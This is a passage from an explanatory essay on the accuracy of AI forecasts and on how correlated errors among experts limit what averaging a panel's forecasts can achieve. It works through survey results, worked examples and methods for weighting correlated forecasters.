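| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (security tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
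| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73.0% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were nearly exact, so about half the respondents must have forecast too high and about half too low. SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern were lower than expected, and revenue was far higher. The forecasters shared large errors on particular questions, but they did not consistently underestimate AI.

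The ranges allow a very rough estimate of ρ. If respondents had erred independently and their ranges were equally good on every question, the last column would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. The actual standard deviation is 11 points, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 between two people's hits and misses. As in the structured elicitations, the errors themselves are more correlated, with a ρ of about 0.3 if they are normally distributed.

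With only seven questions, the data are consistent with any value from about 0.2 to 0.7. The estimate could also be too high, because respondents may have given narrower ranges on some questions, such as revenue. Only about a third to two fifths of those who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may not resemble the rest.

### Forecasts that came too early

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a small team of forecasters published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. The team has since compared the scenario with events and, according to Todd, estimates that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as it described. At that pace, a development the scenario placed two years after publication would arrive about three to ten months late.

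The scenario overestimated the pace of overall progress but underestimated revenue, one of the best-measured consequences of that progress. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

The scenario follows the path its authors considered most likely, but their median dates were later. If events move more slowly than the scenario, that is therefore weaker evidence about their judgement than the same error in a median forecast. The scenario also can't show how correlated the authors' errors were, because they published one agreed account, much as an intelligence agency does.

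Prominent individuals have often expected AI advances far too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 public predictions, five of which have been settled. Four of those five failed, all because the technology arrived more slowly than predicted. These included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only success was a prediction that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025, which the tournament's superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

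Older forecasts were even further off. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In the late 1950s he and Allen Newell had expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about 40.

These cases show that AI specialists can be far too optimistic, but they are poor evidence of how many were. Bold predictions such as Simon's are overrepresented because people remember them, while a researcher who privately expected slow progress in 1965 left no forecast to score. Each prediction also concerns a different question, so there is usually no second forecast to compare it with.

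### Have AI researchers changed their minds together?

AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, has surveyed researchers four times about when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, the year by which respondents gave a 50% chance was:

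| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

None of these forecasts has resolved, so their errors can't be measured directly. If the later surveys are right, the dates in the earlier surveys were too late, but the later surveys could be wrong instead.

The table also can't show whether the same individuals changed their forecasts in the same direction, because each survey drew a new sample. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all the questions from 2016, and both surveys went to authors at two major machine-learning conferences. The later surveys drew on six publication venues, so some of the 12-year shift between 2022 and 2023 could reflect a change in who answered. In the latest survey, 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at leading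 AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

The years in the table come from a combined curve, so they aren't the median respondent's answer, either. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves, and both steps involve judgement calls. The combined date can move by several years because everyone shifted a little or because a minority shifted a lot.

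The surveys do show one large inconsistency that many respondents must share. In the latest survey, researchers' 50% date for when it would be possible to automate every occupation was 2098, which is 56 years after their date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such machines could presumably do the tasks in any occupation, so the dates should be close together. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in wording and definition may contribute. At least one of the two dates must be far off, and averaging in more researchers' answers to the same question would not correct it.

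LEAP offers better evidence about changes of mind because the same 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. They estimated how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity.

The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, but individuals moved in both directions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 15% of participants moved up by more than one point, 11% moved down by more than one point, and 74% stayed within a point of their first answer. If the changes were roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation was about 0.9 points, so the average shift accounts for only about 5% to 16% of the squared change. The rest is individual variation,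 part of which may be noise, since few people can reproduce a probability distribution they wrote nine months earlier.

### When moving together is the right response

Experts who see the same important news should all change their forecasts, so a joint revision is not necessarily evidence of herding. For example, ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ignoring it would have made a researcher's forecasts less accurate without making them more independent.

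Suppose ten experts' errors have a shared variance of 2 and a private variance of 2, so the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5. They then read the same reliable result, which halves the shared variance. All ten revise by the same amount, so their revisions are perfectly correlated, yet ρ falls to 0.33 and the squared error of their average forecast falls from 2.2 to 1.2. A misleading result that raised the shared variance to 3 could have produced equally uniform revisions, but ρ would have risen to 0.6 and the squared error to 3.2.

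A real case in the AI Digest survey falls between these two. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. The later respondents overreacted slightly to the same news, but their typical error was about a third as large.

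Repeated revisions in one direction are more suspicious. If forecasters used all the news available each time, nobody could predict the direction of their next change. The AI Impacts date has moved earlier three times in a row, which might mean researchers react too slowly to news. But if each direction were equally likely, three changes would all go the same way one time in four, and the first change was only two years.

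### One trend behind most of the outcomes

The studies above publish medians, group probabilities and accuracy scores. Their headline results don't include a pairwise error correlation for AI specialists. The institute could calculate one from the individual forecasts it has, but the result would depend heavily on which questions it included.

Most of the resolved questions depend on how quickly large language models improve. Someone who underestimated that in 2022 would have forecast too low on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the olympiad. The effective-number formula applies to questions as well as to people. If a forecaster's errors on any two of these four questions have a correlation of 0.7, the four count as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.7), or about 1.3, independent questions. Adding FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon would raise that number only a little, even though they come from a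 later period.

The common trend also makes the choice of measure unusually important. If two experts' forecasts are both 20 points too low on average across several benchmarks, the uncentred correlation counts this as dependence but the ordinary correlation doesn't. Researchers could check whether this was a lasting bias if they had decades of varied questions, but with only one burst of progress they can't distinguish it from a single large surprise that affected every benchmark at once.

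Questions that depend on more than the models' capabilities would add more evidence than another benchmark. LEAP also includes questions about AI's share of US electricity use, trips in self-driving taxis and sales of drugs discovered with AI, which depend partly on power grids, regulators and clinical trials. Experts could be right about the models and still wrong about all three, and they might overestimate some and underestimate others.

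## Can a correlation from past questions be applied to one that has not resolved?

A correlation from past questions can show roughly how much a panel's average is worth on a new one, but it can't give a precise figure. The usual reasoning is short. Experts' errors on old questions had a ρ of 0.5, so a hundred similar experts who answer a new question are equivalent to about two independent ones. This follows only if four things are true:

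1. The new question resembles the old ones.
2. The new panel has the same mix of experts as the old panels.
3. Shared error is about as large, relative to private error, as it was before.
4. The person using the forecasts wants what the researchers measured, which is closeness to the outcome.

All four can fail, but some failures do much more damage than others.

### How much ρ varies between questions

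Error correlations vary widely even within one profession. In *Forecast Combination with Multiple Models and Expert Correlations*, Soule (2019) calculated the correlation for every pair of forecasters in each of 78 series of quarterly forecasts, covering seven economic indicators in 15 countries. The median pair's correlation ranged from 0.32 in one series to 0.98 in another, and was often above 0.7. An analyst who applied one series' correlation to another could be far off, even though all the series contain economic forecasts for one quarter ahead.

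A record of old questions can also contain less information than its length suggests. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Vasnev, 2026) shows that a combined forecast's errors can be strongly correlated from one period to the next. If errors are normally distributed and 70% of each quarter's error carries over to the next, 40 quarters provide about as much information about the size of the shared error as 14 unrelated questions would.

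One argument for borrowing a value of ρ is that the effective number of experts stays small across Soule's collection. An unlimited panel is equivalent to 3.1 independent experts at a ρ of 0.32 and to 1.0 at 0.98, so someone who picked the wrong series would still be right that a large panel is worth between one and about three independent experts. That conclusion would be badly wrong only if the new question's ρ were far below the old values. At a ρ of 0.05, for example, the limit would be 20 independent experts.

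### Replacing a single ρ with camps

The formula that Diebold and colleagues proved uses the average correlation over all pairs of experts, so differences between pairs do not by themselves prevent a past correlation from being applied to a new question. But the average depends on the mix of pairs, which can differ in a new panel.

Suppose the experts belong to m camps of equal size, like the academics and practitioners in the earlier example. Two experts in the same camp have an error correlation of ρw, and two experts from different camps have a lower one, ρb. Every expert has N/m − 1 colleagues in the same camp and N − N/m in the others. Adding up all the variances and covariances and dividing by N² gives:

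variance of the average, as a share of one expert's = (1 − ρw)/N + (ρw − ρb)/m + ρb

The first term is private error, which shrinks as the panel grows. The second is error that members of a camp share, which shrinks only as the number of camps grows. The third is error that everyone shares, which doesn't shrink.

With 100 experts in four camps, a ρw of 0.7 and a ρb of 0.4, the three terms are 0.003, 0.075 and 0.4. They sum to 0.478, so the panel is equivalent to about 2.1 independent experts. The next table changes the panel but keeps these correlations in every row except the last.

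| Panel | Variance of the average, relative to one expert | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 experts from one camp | 0.703 | 1.4 |
| 4 experts, one from each of four camps | 0.550 | 1.8 |
| 100 experts from four camps | 0.478 | 2.1 |
| 100 experts from 25 camps | 0.415 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited experts and camps | 0.400 | 2.5 |
| 100 experts from four camps, ρb = 0.2 | 0.328 | 3.0 |

Four well-chosen experts do better than a hundred from the same camp. The correlation between camps, ρb, limits the effective number of independent experts to 1/ρb, or 2.5 here. Recruiting more people can't raise this limit, and neither can adding camps that share the same error.

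The average correlation over all pairs in the four-camp panel is 0.47. Using that figure for a panel from a single camp would give an effective number of 2.1 independent forecasters, when the real number is 1.4.

Camps are rarely equal in size. If one camp has 70 of the 100 experts and the other three have ten each, the effective number falls to 1.8, because the large camp dominates the average. Averaging within each camp first and then averaging the four results brings it back to 2.1.

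In a small-scale parallel, *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* compared averaging several people's estimates of a correlation with averaging one person's estimates from several methods. Both improved the estimates, with diminishing returns, but adding people generally helped much more than adding methods. In the terms used here, each person is a camp and that person's methods are its members.

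The camp formula's weakness is that it needs two correlations instead of one, and someone has to sort the experts into camps beforehand. Job titles may be a poor guide for sorting them, since people with different titles can rely on the same data.

### When shared and private error grow at different rates

Because ρ is a ratio, it can stay the same while the errors grow. If a harder question triples every error, the shared and private variances both rise ninefold and ρ doesn't change. This is the best reason to reuse an old ρ even when the old error sizes no longer apply.

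Shared and private error need not grow together. Unforeseeable events add error that all the forecasters share, while guesswork adds private error, as it does on the target questions in structured elicitations. The variance among the new panel's forecasts provides a partial check, because it reflects private error and can be measured before the question resolves. If that variance is four times what it was on the old questions, keeping the old ρ means assuming that the shared variance has also quadrupled.

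Together, the dispersion and an assumed ρ imply how far the average is likely to miss. In a large panel:

squared error of the average = dispersion × ρ/(1 − ρ)

Suppose 100 experts forecast a percentage and their answers have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of these same forecasts will typically miss by 1 point if the experts' errors are independent, by 8 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.4, and by 20 points if the correlation is 0.8.

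Magnus and Vasnev (2023) warn in *On the uncertainty of a combined forecast* that ignoring positive correlation can make the confidence bands around a combined forecast much too narrow. When three or more forecasts are combined, the estimated variance grows without limit as the correlation rises, because when forecasts are certain to be similar, their agreement reveals little. They use this to explain why the Bank of Japan's forecasts so often look more precise than they are. In most cases, they needed a correlation above 0.7 to get reasonable bands.

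### Why one question cannot reveal ρ

An analyst cannot avoid borrowing a value of ρ by waiting for the new question to resolve, because ρ cannot be calculated from that question alone, even with thousands of experts.

Suppose 90% of a large panel turn out to have forecast too low. If p is the share on one side, the average product of two members' error signs (+1 or −1) is about (2p − 1)², or 0.64 here. That figure could come from an error correlation ρ of 0.84 or, as with Cooke's net agreement, from independent experts who each had a 90% chance of forecasting too low. Adding experts would make the estimate of p more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

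If the experts' errors are highly correlated but unbiased, the split on the next question will probably be lopsided too, but it is equally likely to go in either direction. If the experts share a bias, about 90% of them should be too low again. Five unrelated questions on which most of the panel missed in the same direction every time would be fairly good evidence of a bias, because unbiased experts would produce such a run only one time in 16. An analyst could then correct for the bias on the next question. The ordinary correlation can't be calculated from one question, because each expert's mean error is then the error itself, and subtracting it leaves zero.

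It is not unusual for more forecasts to fall on one side of the true value than the other. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters to test the hypothesis that individual judgements scatter symmetrically around the true value, and rejected it.

With answers to many questions, researchers can separate the effect of the question from the effect of the forecaster. The model in *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates* (Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf, 2026) gives each forecaster a skill level and each question a difficulty level. In this model, difficulty creates correlation because it affects everyone who answers the question. On probability estimates from 85 people for 180 questions, the model had better Brier scores than models that treated forecasters as independent, and those models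 were overconfident. The method depends on having those 180 questions. With only one unresolved question, nobody can tell whether it is easy and everyone is right, or whether it misleads everyone.

### Predicting the outcome or weighing the evidence

A pension fund that buys bonds because of a panel's inflation forecast loses money if the forecast is wrong, whether the economists misread the data or a war broke out. The fund needs to know how far the panel's average forecast may be from the outcome, so errors from common shocks count. A central banker may instead use the panel to learn what today's data imply about inflation. The right answer is then the forecast someone would make from all the present evidence without mistakes, and a later war can't make that answer wrong.

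The two uses therefore have different values of ρ. If each term stands for a variance and the three are unrelated:

ρ for the outcome = (common shock + shared bias) / (common shock + shared bias + private error)

ρ for the evidence = shared bias / (shared bias + private error)

For example, let the variance from common shocks be 3, from shared bias 0.25 and from private error 0.75. For a panel of 100:

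| | Distance from the outcome | Distance from what the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| One expert's squared error | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared error of the average | 3.26 | 0.26 |
| Effective number | 1.2 | 3.9 |

Averaging reduces squared error by the same 0.74 in both columns. That is a small share of the error measured against an outcome nobody could have foreseen, but most of the error measured against a correct reading of the evidence. So a panel can predict the outcome poorly and still give a good estimate of what the current evidence supports.

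Published correlations compare forecasts with outcomes, so they are estimates for the first use. For the second use, a published ρ is better treated as an upper limit, because removing unforeseeable shocks can only lower it. It is hard to say by how much, because nobody can observe the ideal forecast or measure the experts' distance from it.

The panel's forecasts may also be the wrong thing to collect for the second use. In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) argue for combining the experts' evidence instead of only their probabilities, because very different evidence can lead to the same group probability.

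Suppose two people have each watched ten tosses of a possibly biased coin and seen seven heads. If they started with no idea of the bias, each should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 67%. If they watched the same tosses, their combined estimate should still be 67%. If they watched different tosses, they have seen 14 heads in 20 between them, and the combined estimate should be 68%. These estimates are nearly identical, but if the next ten tosses all come up tails, the combined estimate should fall to 36% if they had watched the same tosses and only to 47% if they had watched different ones. An organiser could find the overlap by asking which tosses each person saw, without waiting for any question to resolve.

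### When ρ itself is uncertain

Anyone who applies a ρ from past questions to a new one should be unsure of it, and that uncertainty lowers the effective number. Suppose the panel is very large and ρ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. The effective number would be 2.5 in the first case and 1.25 in the second, but with ρ uncertain it is lower than their average of 1.88.

When the correlation for an unresolved question is uncertain, average the expected squared errors rather than the effective numbers of experts. Suppose one expert's error variance is 1, and the average forecast's expected squared error is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, depending on the correlation. The overall expected squared error is then 0.6, equivalent to 1/0.6, or 1.67, independent experts. Averaging the effective numbers for the two cases would give 1.88. The gap grows with the uncertainty. If the two values are 0.1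 and 0.9, averaging the effective numbers gives 5.6, but the correct figure is 2.0.

This calculation assumes that the size of an expert's error is known. On an unresolved question, only the dispersion of the forecasts is visible, and the same dispersion implies much larger errors when ρ is high. If the dispersion is 1, a single expert's error variance is 1.67 at a ρ of 0.4 and 5 at 0.8, while the error variance of the experts' average is 0.67 and 4, respectively. The expected error variance is 3.33 for one expert and 2.33 for the average, so the effective number drops to 1.43. The possibility of a high ρ affects these expected values more because the errors would be larger.

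Some people will not want to assign probabilities to different values of ρ. *Combining forecasts in the presence of ambiguity over correlation structures* models a decision-maker who sets only a limit on how correlated the forecasts might be, then considers every possibility within it. The range of predictions that remain depends on this limit and on the prediction that would follow if the forecasts were independent. A higher limit creates more uncertainty and can make people more cautious. But if the forecasts would be relatively precise under independence, they can still encourage risky decisions whatever the true correlation is.

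### Estimating correlations from few data

Analysts who do have a record of past forecasts may be tempted to estimate too much from it. To find the weights that would have minimised past errors, they must estimate every expert's error variance and every pair's covariance. For ten experts, that is 55 numbers, often from fewer than 20 questions. The same problem made the weights on the four econometric models so erratic.

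Soule, Grushka-Cockayne and Merrick (2024), in *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data*, estimate each expert's accuracy separately but use one common correlation for all pairs. With ten experts, this requires 11 estimates instead of 55. They derive the best form for the common correlation and offer Bayesian estimators, which start from a prior assumption and adjust it as data accumulate.

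The assumed common correlation has a large effect on the weights. Suppose one of ten experts has half the error variance of the other nine. That expert's weight should be 18% if the correlation is zero, 37% if it is 0.3, and 98% if it is 0.7. When errors are highly correlated, the other experts mostly repeat the best expert's errors and add more of their own. But after only eight or ten questions, the expert who looks best may just have been lucky, and assuming a high correlation would then put almost all the weight on the wrong person.

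Soule's dissertation, which introduced the method, tested this with simulated experts whose true correlations were mostly well above 0.4. The next table shows how much smaller the absolute error of a ten-expert panel's combined forecast was than that of an average expert.

| Method | 8 past questions | 20 past questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 24% | 24% |
| Every covariance estimated | −22% | 26% |
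| Common correlation, estimated as the average over pairs | 34% | 39% |
| Common correlation fixed at 0.3 | 40% | 43% |

Estimating every covariance from eight questions did worse than relying on an average expert. Fixing the correlation at 0.3 did best, although 0.3 was usually too low.

On real data the advantage was smaller. Weights based on a correlation of 0.3 beat the simple average on 52% to 55% of individual economic forecasts, depending on how many past quarters Soule used, and on 56% to 61% of estimates in a collection of experiments, where people's errors were less correlated. The best value for the common correlation was nearly the same in the earlier and later halves of the economic data. This is some evidence that the value is stable over time, but weaker evidence that it applies across subjects. When Soule chose the best value from the first 30 forecasts in each of seven Latin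 American series, it was 0.8 for Argentine growth and zero for Argentina's exchange rate. On the later forecasts, these tailored values did no better on average than 0.3.

The method does little for a panel without a track record. If there is no evidence that some experts are more accurate than others, and the error correlation is the same for every pair of experts, the method weights everyone equally and produces a simple average, whatever that correlation is.

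A ρ of 0.3 works because it keeps the weights from reacting too strongly to errors in the estimates of skill, not because it measures how correlated experts are. In many of Soule's economic series, the typical pair's correlation was above 0.7. At 0.7, a panel is worth at most 1.4 independent experts, whereas at 0.3 the limit would be 3.3. The same conflict arises in investing, where Menchero and Li (2020), in *Correlation Shrinkage*, found that moving estimated correlations towards zero may help in choosing a portfolio but typically makes forecasts of its risk worse, sometimes by a large margin. An analyst with a panel of experts may likewise need a deliberately low ρ for setting the weights and a realistic one for estimating how far off the weighted average could be.
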